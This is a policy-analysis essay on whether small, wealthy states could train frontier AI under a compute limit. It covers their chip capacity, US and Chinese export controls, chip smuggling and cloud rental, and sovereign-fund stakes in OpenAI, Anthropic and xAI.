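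G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, is building the Stargate UAE site and probably owns the chips, but OpenAI and Oracle will operate it, according to Converge Digest's *Stargate UAE*. Epoch AI lists OpenAI as the user. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42. If he ordered the company to take over the machines, it would have the chips but lose OpenAI's software and the American engineers who kept everything running. It would also risk losing later deliveries, which most of the planned gigawatt depends on. The UAE has already agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in data centres in the United States in return for American chips.

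Stargate UAE is the first part of a 5-gigawatt campus that Abu Dhabi has announced. Officials began to rethink the rest after Iran attacked the Gulf states, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). In March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and in April Iran's armed forces published a video with a map of the Stargate site. The later phases will now probably go to several locations, some of them underground. G42 says work on the campus is going as planned. Spreading out the data centres would protect them from missiles but make them less useful for a single very large training run, which needs extremely fast connections between chips.

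The UAE also has more experience of developing models than its neighbours. To train Falcon 180B, the Technology Innovation Institute rented up to 4,096 of Nvidia's older A100 chips from Amazon, so even the country's best-known model was trained on a foreign company's machines. Its later Falcon models were smaller. Abu Dhabi's AI university and G42 released K2 Think in 2025. Its developers started from Qwen 2.5, an open-weight model by the Chinese company Alibaba, and trained it further to reason through problems. Building on another developer's open model is cheap and can produce good results on mathematics tests, but it leaves the developer dependent on what others choose to publish. The university has since trained its own 70-billion-parameter base model.

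### Saudi Arabia and Qatar

Saudi Arabia's announcements are nearly as large as the UAE's, but the deliveries it can count on are much smaller. Its state-backed AI company, Humain, announced plans in November 2025 to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips. On the same day, the US Commerce Department authorised Humain and G42 to buy up to 35,000 GB300s, one of Nvidia's newest chips (Soliman 2026, *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*). Humain's latest programme with Nvidia covers about 27,000 chips and up to 84 megawatts, starting in the last quarter of 2026 (Hancock 2026, *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk*).

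A GB300 has about the computing power of 2.5 H100s, so 35,000 of them equal about 88,000 H100s. Even that many would let Humain match Grok 4's training compute in five and a half months, if it had them all in one place and used them for nothing else. Saudi Arabia is therefore one or two large deliveries away from having the hardware, though much of its planned capacity is for a foreign tenant. The biggest single project, a 500-megawatt data centre, is a partnership with Elon Musk's xAI.

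Aramco, the state oil company, built Metabrain mainly for industrial use. Humain's own model, ALLaM, has 34 billion parameters and specialises in Arabic. Neither project shows that Saudi Arabia could train a frontier system, but Aramco has completed a larger training run than Falcon's.

Qatar is stronger as an owner than as a host or developer. Its sovereign fund has invested in Anthropic, and in December 2025 its new state AI company, Qai, announced a $20 billion infrastructure venture with the Canadian investor Brookfield. Owning shares in Anthropic may teach Qatar something about the business, but it does not enable Qatar to train a rival model. Researchers in Qatar have produced two versions of Fanar, an Arabic model, training the smaller one from scratch on about a trillion tokens and building the other on Google's open-weight Gemma.

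### Singapore, Israel and Switzerland

These three states, by contrast, have skilled people but few chips. Switzerland and Singapore have the most AI researchers per head of any country, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

Singapore has little land or spare electricity, and it stopped approving new data centres for about three years from 2019. Companies such as DayOne have built in Malaysia instead. Singapore's national language model, SEA-LION, is meant to cover Southeast Asian languages that the big developers neglect, not to reach the frontier. The first versions were small models trained from scratch, while later ones adapt open-weight models from Google, Alibaba and others, which is a sensible use of a modest budget.

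Israel has a large AI workforce, but much of it works for foreign companies, including thousands of engineers at Nvidia. The best-known domestic developer is AI21 Labs, a private company. Its Jamba 1.5 Large, released in 2024, has 398 billion parameters, of which 94 billion are active at a time. One of the country's larger AI sites belongs to Nebius, a cloud company based in the Netherlands, and holds about 4,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, or roughly 9,000 H100-equivalents. The site could exceed 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute in a little over three days, but a training run the size of Grok 4's would take it more than four years.

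Switzerland is the only small state considered here whose public institutions own and operate a supercomputer and have trained a large model on it. Two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre built the model, Apertus, on Alps, a machine in Lugano with more than 10,000 Nvidia chips about as fast as the H100. They published the weights, training data and code. Switzerland has nearly complete control over Alps, since no foreign operator could object if the government redirected it to a secret project. But Alps is too small for a frontier system. At full use it could pass 10²⁵ FLOP in about a month, but it would need nearly four years to match the compute used to train Grok 4. The climate scientists and physicists who share the machine would also notice if they lost access. The UAE will have a large enough computer but only partial control over it.

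### France as a comparison

France has about seven times Switzerland's population, a strong tradition in mathematics and the leading European developer, Mistral AI. Mistral trained its Large 3 model, released in December 2025, on 3,000 H200 chips. The H200 has more memory than the H100 but does arithmetic at the same speed, so 3,000 of them perform about 10²⁵ FLOP in three months. That would put Mistral in the same range as Aramco and far below the American companies.

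AGSI's *A Gulf-European Pathway to Middle Power AI* reports that in June 2026 Mistral, the French state investment bank Bpifrance and Abu Dhabi's investment company MGX announced plans for up to 3 gigawatts of data centres across France. Mistral would get priority access. At the density planned for Stargate UAE, 3 gigawatts would hold about 6 million H100-equivalents, roughly as much as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI together used at the end of 2025. The project is still only an announcement, and Epoch AI finds that even one gigawatt takes about two years to build. If France needs Gulf money and American chips to compete, a state the size of Qatar seems unlikely to build a frontier system alone.

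### Can money buy the missing people?

A rich government might reply that it can hire the people it lacks. The best evidence for this is xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023 with researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other leading labs. Less than two years later, it trained the first known model above 10²⁶ FLOP. Abu Dhabi's record is also some evidence. It founded its AI university in 2019 and the Technology Innovation Institute a year later, and by 2023 the institute had released one of the largest open-weight models in the world.

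Money has not always been enough to build a leading AI laboratory, though. Microsoft and Amazon each own more AI chips than any small state and have ample money to spend, but Epoch AI judges that their internal laboratories are much less advanced than those of Google and Meta. They may have tried less hard to build their own models because they could sell access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's. A Gulf government with a stake in those two companies has a similar reason to try less hard.

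xAI also recruited in Silicon Valley, where changing employer doesn't mean changing country. A government that was breaking an international agreement would have to persuade people to move abroad and work on a project that their own governments regarded as dangerous. Those governments could make the work a crime. On the other hand, a pause would leave many experienced researchers with less to do, and some of them would disagree with it. If 10,000 people have the relevant skills, a number within Scher and colleagues' range, a team of 200 needs only 2% of them. A state with unlimited money could probably find that many, although a sudden wave of departures to Abu Dhabi would be hard to keep quiet.

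Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, advises middle powers against developing their own frontier systems because catching up with the United States looks very hard. It suggests they host data centres for the leading companies in return for guaranteed access to the best models. A state that can use a frontier system has less reason to build one, so this bargain might also help keep small states inside an agreement.

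But Forethought is describing a case in which the United States keeps advancing. A limit would remove a latecomer's main obstacle, which is that the leaders advance faster than it can follow. If the leaders stopped at 10²⁷ FLOP, a state with a few hundred thousand H100-equivalents would only have to repeat what several companies had already done, with help from published research, open-weight models and former employees. The UAE could be in that position within a year or two if it had full use of the chips on its territory.

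## Who controls the supply of AI chips, and how well do the controls hold?

None of the small states considered so far can make advanced AI chips. They depend on a supply chain that runs mainly through the United States, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea. The United States has used its position in that chain to restrict China's access to these chips since October 2022, and the results are the best available evidence of what would happen if the suppliers tried to exclude a small state.

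### From design to data centre

An AI chip is usually a package of several pieces of silicon. One or more logic dies do the arithmetic. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) next to them supply data fast enough to keep the logic dies busy.

| Stage | Leading firms | Home countries | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon | United States | Nvidia designs most AI chips |
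| Machines for printing the finest circuits | ASML | Netherlands | One maker |
| Fabrication of logic dies | TSMC | Taiwan | About 90% of the most advanced chips |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States | Two or three firms dominate |
| Packaging | TSMC | Taiwan | TSMC packages Nvidia's leading chips |
| Servers | Supermicro, Dell and many others | United States, Taiwan and elsewhere | Many firms |

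Nvidia designs a smaller share of AI chips than it once did, though the notes to a draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It credit it with the vast majority. Google designs its own chips, called TPUs, and its partner Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That is about a third of Nvidia's quarterly average, since Nvidia should ship about 23 million H100-equivalents in the whole year. Nvidia and Google are both American, so this shift leaves Washington's control over chip design intact.

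Lithography machines print circuit patterns on silicon with light. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML makes machines that use it. A chipmaker without these machines can expose the same layer several times with older ones, as China's SMIC does, but this is slower and more expensive. Fabrication is nearly as concentrated. Most AI chips have come from versions of a single TSMC process, and *If Anyone Builds It* estimates that only two or three plants can run it.

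Memory chips are now as hard to get as logic chips. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia will use 52% of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2026. TSMC joins the memory and logic chips on a silicon base with thousands of tiny connections, and a flaw at this stage can ruin the whole package.

The supply chain involves few companies up to this point, but many after it. Server makers build the chips into machines and sell them to cloud companies, resellers and other businesses in dozens of countries. A government with influence over TSMC can affect how many AI chips are made. To control who ends up with them, it has to track the servers from buyer to buyer, and most of the known leaks happen at this stage.

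### How American law reaches a factory in Taiwan

An Nvidia chip can travel from Taiwan to a server maker in Malaysia and on to the Gulf without entering the United States. American export controls still apply to it, because the foreign direct product rule treats certain foreign-made goods as American exports.

Roughly, for the rule to cover an AI chip, the chip must be fast enough to fall into a controlled category. It must also be the direct product of listed American technology or software, or come from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. Practically every advanced chip plant uses American tools and design software, so the rule covers practically every advanced AI chip. The seller needs a US licence if the destination or the buyer is on a restricted list, even if neither party is American. A seller that ignores the rule risks prosecution and losing access to the American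 technology it depends on.

The US rule for AI chips once applied only to certain destinations but now applies worldwide, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The United States therefore already has the legal means to cut off any small state, by adding it to the list of countries that need a licence and then refusing the licences.

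The United States has less complete control over chipmaking equipment. In December 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the same approach to this equipment in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions*, but it exempted exports from countries such as the Netherlands and Japan, which have their own controls. Some US senators support a proposal to make those two allies match American restrictions on sales to Chinese chipmakers, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). A lasting ban on selling chipmaking equipment to a holdout would therefore need the Dutch and Japanese governments to take part.

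### Three changes of policy towards third countries

The first US export controls on AI chips, in October 2022, targeted China. A year later the US also began to require licences for exports to many other countries, including the Gulf states, partly because chips sold there might be sent on to China. In 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created a simpler procedure for exporting chips to foreign data centres it had vetted.

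In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to control AI chip exports worldwide. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close partners, including Japan, France and Taiwan, could buy chips almost freely. About two dozen countries under American arms embargoes, including China, could expect to be refused. All other countries were in the middle tier, including the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Singapore, Israel and Switzerland.

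Each middle-tier country could import 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP) between 2025 and 2027, with exceptions for small orders and approved companies. TPP is the measure of chip speed in American export law:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800, so the cap was equivalent to about 50,000 H100s. Running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, that many chips would need about nine and a half months to match the training compute of Grok 4. The cap would therefore have allowed a middle-tier country roughly enough chips to complete one such run. The first phase of Stargate UAE, with the computing power of 253,000 H100s, would have been about five times the cap and would have needed an exception.

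The rule never took full effect. Most of its requirements were due to start on 15 May 2025, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). That month, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule. According to Morrison Foerster, exporters were unsure for the next year and a half which parts still applied.

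The administration made deals with individual governments instead of setting a general cap. The November 2025 licences for G42 and Humain required both companies to meet security and reporting conditions, in addition to the Emirates' earlier promises about China and investment. Such conditions give Washington continuing influence because a buyer that breaks them may not receive the next shipment, but they do little about chips that have already arrived.

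The administration also relaxed its policy towards China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) let officials consider, case by case, sales to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000, including Nvidia's H200, which does arithmetic as fast as the H100. So the United States, which would have to lead any campaign to deny chips to a holdout, was willing to sell its main rival chips good enough for frontier training.

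### The rule of November 2026

The latest rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, tightened the controls again. It formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule and restored licence requirements for several groups of countries, one of which includes the Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Qatar. It also added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where the US government sees a higher than normal risk that chips will be passed on. Companies headquartered in the United States can still send chips to these five countries for their own use if the exporter files reports. In practice, this favours data centres whose owners the US government can most easily pressure.

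Other parts of the rule deal with remote access. A Chinese company that can't import Nvidia chips could previously rent them in Malaysia, usually without breaking any American rule. Sellers now need a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies from China, Macau or other countries under an arms embargo. That is equal to

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

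If 760 H100s ran continuously at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, they would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 38 days and 10²⁵ in a little over a year. They would need half a century to match the compute used to train Grok 4. The threshold is therefore low enough to prevent frontier training at a single site, but not low enough to prevent a training run that exceeds the lowest compute limits campaigners have proposed. Linked data centres count as one. The restriction also applies if the chips' use changes after delivery, so a data centre can't import them for a local customer and then rent them to a Chinese one.

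According to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), sellers and data centres must check who ultimately owns their customers. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) explains that if a country tolerates evasion, the United States may restrict imports from it or tighten its licence requirements. An AI agreement would need similar penalties against states that help a holdout.

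The remote access provisions don't restrict an Emirati or Singaporean company that rents chips elsewhere. To exclude the Emirates, Washington would have to extend these provisions to Emirati customers. The new rule also dropped the AI Diffusion Rule's special controls on the weights of advanced closed models. A state that obtained finished weights could run the model with far less computing power than training it would take.

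### Pax Silica

These controls work better if other suppliers join. In December 2025 the US State Department launched Pax Silica, a group meant to secure the supply of chips, minerals and energy for AI. It began with eleven signatories, according to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* (2026). By the following summer it had grown to 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, which also records complaints that the group is unfocused and not binding.

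On 15 November 2026 ten of its members signed the San Francisco Declaration: the United States, Japan, South Korea, India, Australia, Britain, Israel, Singapore, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. They agreed on which technologies and infrastructure need protection, including from illicit transfers, and proposed five working groups. The declaration creates no trade bans or treaty obligations, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026).

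Neither the Netherlands nor Taiwan signed, although their firms ASML and TSMC are among the hardest in the supply chain to replace. South Korea, which makes much of the world's HBM, did sign. So did the Emirates, Qatar, Singapore and Israel, small states that might otherwise be expected to hold out against limits. Joining the suppliers' group, at least on paper, may make them more reluctant to defy it. But membership doesn't make the United States trust them. The day after Singapore signed, the United States announced that it would require licences for chip sales there because of the risk of diversion.

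### China as a second supplier

A state that couldn't buy American chips might turn to China. American officials faced this concern when they debated chip sales to the Gulf. In 2024 The Washington Institute's *Semiconductors, AI, and the Gulf* warned that an overprotective policy could push countries towards America's adversaries. How much this matters depends on whether China has chips to spare.

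Huawei is China's leading AI chip designer. Epoch AI expects it to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, with the combined computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s. That is less than 4% of what Nvidia will ship. Huawei's best current chip is about half as fast as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

Other estimates are similar. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027, even with generous assumptions about Huawei's production. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 1–2% as much as the United States in 2026. DIGITIMES's *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy* puts Chinese companies' share of the world market at 13%, but it counts chips rather than computing power.

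Memory is the main obstacle. Epoch AI estimates that, of the 1.5 million chips, only about 240,000 will use HBM made in China and half will use slower memory, which makes them less suitable for training. The rest rely on smuggled HBM and on stocks that Chinese firms built up before American controls took effect in December 2024. Those stocks should run out this year. *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026) found that, as of late November, no Chinese company was making HBM in volume and Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming a source.

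Logic dies limit China's chip production less than memory does. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* calculates that SMIC could make tens of millions of dies a year for Huawei's chips if it used all its advanced capacity for them, but China would need enough memory to match. If Huawei relies on Chinese HBM, Epoch AI expects it to reach only about 1 million H100-equivalents a year by 2028, about 1% of Nvidia's output. On very optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million in 2030.

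These comparisons show that China is far from matching American production, but a holdout doesn't need to match Nvidia. A set of chips equal to 100,000 H100s would be about 11% of Huawei's output in 2026. Huawei has already built a data centre of about that size for its own use, at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI estimates that the site has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, which would be about 105,000 H100-equivalents. In theory, the site could match Grok 4's training compute in less than five months.

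Real training would probably take longer because Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips but couldn't complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on hand, and went back to Nvidia. A small state with less experience could expect worse problems, though Huawei's software should improve as more Chinese developers use it.

China also has little reason to export scarce chips. In September Huawei admitted that it couldn't make enough to meet demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). A large export order would leave Chinese developers with even fewer, though Beijing might accept that to win an ally in the Gulf.

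China is also giving itself more power to refuse AI exports. In October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but not using them through websites, apps or programming interfaces, and it exempts technology that is already public. Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register exports covered by the draft in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*. The ministry says most AI technology will remain freely exportable and that one aim of the controls is to prevent misuse.

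If China joined a limit on frontier AI, it could use these powers to keep Huawei's clusters away from a holdout. If China didn't join, a few exported clusters would matter much less than what it could build at home.

### How many chips have reached China

Smugglers have brought large numbers of AI chips into China despite the controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that they had brought in the equivalent of about 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, with a 90% chance that the true figure lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of all the AI computing power in China, and the top of the range would be more than half.

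The estimate combines two methods. One starts from cases in indictments and news investigations, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling, which gives a median of about 530,000. The other multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by their likely sales, which gives about 700,000. It is mildly reassuring that the totals are similar when the evidence is so different, but both methods depend on guesses about what investigators have missed.

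CNAS (2025), an American security think tank, had earlier estimated the smuggling for 2024 alone. The newsletter ChinaTalk later extended its figures through 2025. Epoch AI compares the results, here in H100-equivalents:

| Estimate | Period | Central figure | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 159,000 | 64,000–419,000 |
| ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
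| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 663,000 | 294,000–1.6 million |

The later two estimates draw on the one from CNAS, so the three are not independent. All three indicate that smuggling grew quickly. Epoch AI estimates that it tripled between 2024 and 2025, partly because tighter controls made smuggled chips more valuable.

Two cases account for most of the publicly alleged diversion. In one, US prosecutors charged employees of the server maker Supermicro with diverting Nvidia servers worth $2.5 billion. The indictment explicitly states that $510 million worth of them went to China, but other passages suggest that more than half of the total did. In the other, according to press reports, the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. These allegations remain largely unproven. One of the cases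 that ended in a plea deal involved only 1,776 chips.

Trade statistics also suggest that chips are being smuggled into China. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Customs figures often differ for innocent reasons, so the gap doesn't prove smuggling.

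Official action has been so slow that an investigation could easily outlast a nine-month training run. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, according to ABC News. It asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. A month later, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American and Singaporean officials inspected the company. The Justice Department then took over, and its criminal investigation was still open in November 2026. Singapore has confirmed that it investigated possible false declarations about servers that passed through the country.

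The controls have nevertheless had a large effect. China has rich technology companies and enormous demand, yet only about 10% of the AI computing power installed since 2022 is there, even counting Chinese-made chips. Smuggling has raised China's total by about half, but not close to the US total.

### Renting chips abroad

These figures exclude chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which may be a bigger gap in the controls. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that companies sold AI chips equal to about 20 million H100s between 2022 and 2025, and that about 9 million of these are available to rent. A frontier training run on 100,000 H100s would use about 1% of the rentable supply.

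In practice, a customer can't rent that many chips at short notice. The leading AI companies reserve large blocks years ahead, and a training run needs chips close together in one data centre or a few well-connected ones. A cloud company would notice such an order, but it would have difficulty knowing who the customer really is. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the United States can't enforce its existing policies without some form of customer identification. The November rule requires these checks for companies linked to China and other embargoed countries, but no one knows yet how well data centres will carry them out.

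### Could the suppliers keep a small state out?

The record in China doesn't apply directly to a small state, but in one respect it makes keeping chips from one look harder. A state would need about 50,000 H100s to match Grok 4 within nine months, only about a tenth of the computing power that Epoch AI thinks smugglers brought into China in 2025. Smuggled chips can cost up to twice the normal price, but an extra billion dollars or so wouldn't stop a Gulf government that had already decided to defy a treaty.

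But China also has advantages that a small state lacks. Dozens of sellers there trade in smuggled chips, and selling them is legal. Buyers range from universities to technology giants, and many of the reported orders were for a few hundred chips. A frontier project needs tens of thousands in one place, and a country with a handful of large data centres would find it hard to explain that many.

Epoch AI guesses that investigators have found roughly a quarter of the diverted chips, with a plausible range of 10% to 80%. Suppose a small state needed ten shipments of 5,000 chips each, and each shipment had an independent 25% chance of discovery. The chance that all ten would go unnoticed is 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%. If each shipment had a 10% chance of discovery, the chance that all ten would go unnoticed would be about 35%. Real shipments are less independent, because one arrest can expose a whole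 network. Investigators also often discover a shipment after the chips have arrived, when suppliers can stop only the next one. Proposed location checks built into the chips might shorten that delay.

Legal purchases are therefore the easiest route to close. The licence requirements already cover the Gulf and Singapore, and Washington could extend them to Switzerland by changing a list. Blocking remote access would require new rules for customers from the excluded state, and cloud companies in many countries would have to apply them. Export controls cannot reach chips already in the country, which in the Emirates will soon include the chips in the first phase of Stargate UAE.

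The suppliers would also have to remain willing to exclude the state. Within two years, the United States announced a worldwide cap and abandoned it, and approved large sales to the Gulf. It also opened the way for H200 sales to China, then tightened its rules again. In the Megaspeed case, the Treasury Secretary complained that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports. President Trump suggested that the department might have held back to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China, ABC News reports.

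The United States would have less to lose by offending a small state than a larger one, but the losses would not always be small. If Washington stopped chip deliveries to Stargate UAE, OpenAI and Nvidia would lose business, and the Emirates could withdraw some of its investment in the American AI industry.

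## What can state-backed money buy?

The Emirates couldn't hurt the United States by withdrawing their investment unless American AI companies needed the money. Governments have bought into these companies mainly through sovereign wealth funds, which invest a state's savings or its oil and gas income, and through companies those funds own. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all have such shareholders. Most of these states haven't published how much they spent, and what they get in return is even harder to establish.

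### Who has invested

Abu Dhabi owns shares in all three companies through MGX, a technology investor that the sovereign fund Mubadala and the AI company G42 launched in 2024. Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026) reports that MGX's chairman is Sheikh Tahnoun, the national security adviser, who also controls G42. In February, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026) reported that MGX was aiming to manage more than $100 billion. It has since closed its first fund with $49 billion, $4 billion above target, according to Varghese (2026) in *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*. Some of the money came from global investors and other sovereign funds in the region, Semafor reports, and Dina (2026), in *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders*, describes this as a first for the emirate.

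The Qatar Investment Authority has invested in Anthropic and xAI. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund backs Humain, which put $3 billion into xAI shortly before SpaceX absorbed it. Humain therefore now holds SpaceX shares. *The Gulf states are betting big on AI* (Hancock, 2026) traces these stakes. Singapore has two state investors, GIC and Temasek. GIC has put more than $4.5 billion into Anthropic and owned about 1% of it in October, according to *Anthropic IPO to drive blockbuster gains for Iconiq, Spark, GIC* (The Business Times, 2026).

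The table lists the main fundraising rounds of 2026 in which these investors took part.

| Month | Company | Total raised | State-backed investors | Their part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | xAI | $20 billion | Humain, MGX | Humain $3 billion; MGX undisclosed |
| February | Anthropic | $30 billion | GIC, MGX | Undisclosed |
| March | OpenAI | $122 billion | MGX | Undisclosed, at most $12 billion |
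| May | Anthropic | $65 billion | GIC, MGX, Temasek, Qatar Investment Authority | Undisclosed |
| November | Anthropic (stock market listing) | $107 billion | MGX | Undisclosed |

Being named a leader of a funding round is weak evidence of how much an investor paid. MGX co-led OpenAI's round in March, but OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) had already announced $50 billion from Amazon, $30 billion from Nvidia and $30 billion from the Japanese investor SoftBank, which left $12 billion for MGX and all the other investors. Anthropic's $65 billion round in May had six co-leaders, including GIC, and a longer list of significant investors that included MGX and Temasek (GIC, 2026). Zawya's *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round* reports that the Qatari fund also joined.

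MGX's stake in Anthropic can be estimated from its investment gain. MGX told Bloomberg that it had an unrealised gain of about $20 billion when Anthropic's shares closed their first day at $97.17. Even if MGX had paid nothing for its shares, it would have needed at least 206 million of them to gain that much. Anthropic has around 18 billion shares, judging by Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, which puts a block of 846.8 million at about 5% of the company before the listing. MGX therefore owns at least a little over 1% of Anthropic, and would own more than 2% only if it had paid over $15 billion.

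China's state funds invest mostly at home. The third phase of its national chip fund, known as the Big Fund, started in May 2024 with 344 billion yuan, or about $47 billion. In January 2025 it helped set up a 60-billion-yuan fund for AI. City governments have also invested in developers such as Z.ai. This money bears on whether China would accept a limit, but it gives Beijing no stake in the American companies.

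State-backed investors also buy data centres. MGX and its partners agreed in 2025 to buy Aligned Data Centers, an American operator, for about $40 billion. They have completed the purchase and committed another $5 billion to expand the company. MGX's share of the money is undisclosed. MGX is also a partner in the planned French campus with Mistral, and Qatar's AI company has a $20 billion venture with Brookfield.

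### Would the frontier slow without them?

The four private rounds in the table raised $237 billion. MGX has spread its $49 billion fund over 14 companies, some of which don't develop frontier models. Even if it had spent the entire fund on those four rounds, it would have supplied only about a fifth of the money. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October, and GIC's $4.5 billion is about 3% of that.

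Corporate investors commit far more money than state-backed ones. Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank supplied 90% of OpenAI's March round. Nolan (2026) reports that Google promised Anthropic up to $40 billion in April, although $30 billion of that depended on milestones. The cloud companies spend even more on their own businesses. In February, Amazon forecast about $200 billion of capital spending for 2026, and Alphabet, Google's parent, forecast between $175 billion and $185 billion. MGX's fund, which it will invest over several years, is about an eighth of what Amazon and Alphabet together planned to spend in 2026.

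Public markets are now another source of capital. Lim (2026), in *Anthropic’s listing draws massive interest from S’pore retail investors*, reports that investors ordered six to seven times as many shares as Anthropic was selling. The sale raised $81.3 billion, so at least $400 billion of orders went unfilled. Investors often ask for more than they want when they expect to receive only a fraction, so the true surplus was surely smaller. But it would have to be about ten times smaller before the loss of MGX and GIC left a gap. OpenAI can also still raise money privately. It took in $11 billion in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026).

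A lack of state money probably wouldn't slow Anthropic down in the next year. Mowshowitz reports that it had $131 billion on hand in October, and *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) puts its net proceeds from the listing and the accompanying private sale at about $117 billion. In the twelve months after September, $70.7 billion of its spending commitments fall due.

The longer term is less certain. Anthropic has committed to spend roughly $900 billion, nearly all of it on computing, and will have to pay for this out of revenue or raise more money. If share prices fell sharply, private investors might leave while a government with a thirty-year plan stayed. Gulf funds have tolerated losses before. The Saudi fund and the UAE's Mubadala both backed SoftBank's first Vision Fund, whose failed investments included the office company WeWork, and both countries are now spending heavily on AI.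 State money also matters more to a company that finds it harder to raise capital. Humain supplied 15% of xAI's January round, a larger share than any state-backed investor can have had in OpenAI's.

### Profit and influence

The simplest explanation for these investments is that they have made a lot of money. GIC's 1% stake in Anthropic was worth nearly $10 billion at the company's May valuation, about twice what GIC is known to have invested. MGX owns shares in three competing developers and will do well if any of them does. An investor that wanted to steer the technology might have put its money into one company and bargained for a board seat.

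Anthropic's shareholders can't easily steer the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), which it filed before listing, describes a single share that the seven founders hold jointly and that carries 50.1% of the general vote. The ordinary shares together carry the rest. The general vote elects three of the seven directors, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, elects the other four. Amazon and Google own 14.6% and 13.4% of the company, but their shares have no vote except where the law requires one. According to the filing, ordinary shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a vote.

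About a third of Anthropic's shares are non-voting, so a fund with 2% of the company, all in ordinary shares, would have about 1.5% of the general vote. That could matter if the founders fell out. If most of them can't agree on how to use their special share, its votes are split in the same proportions as those of the ordinary shares. The special share disappears if the company that holds it has fewer than three founders left in it for 90 days. Even then, the other shareholders would choose three directors and the trust would choose four.

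The other two developers also limit what a minority investor can do. A nonprofit foundation appoints OpenAI's directors, and Elon Musk controls SpaceX. Humain calls itself a "significant" minority shareholder of xAI, but that description gives it no rights. No state-backed investor is known to have a director at any of the three. Spark Capital is the only venture capital firm known to have one at Anthropic, and it invested $75 million in 2023, far less than GIC. Early investors can ask for a seat because the company needs them. By the time the sovereign funds offered billions, Anthropic had plenty of other willing investors.

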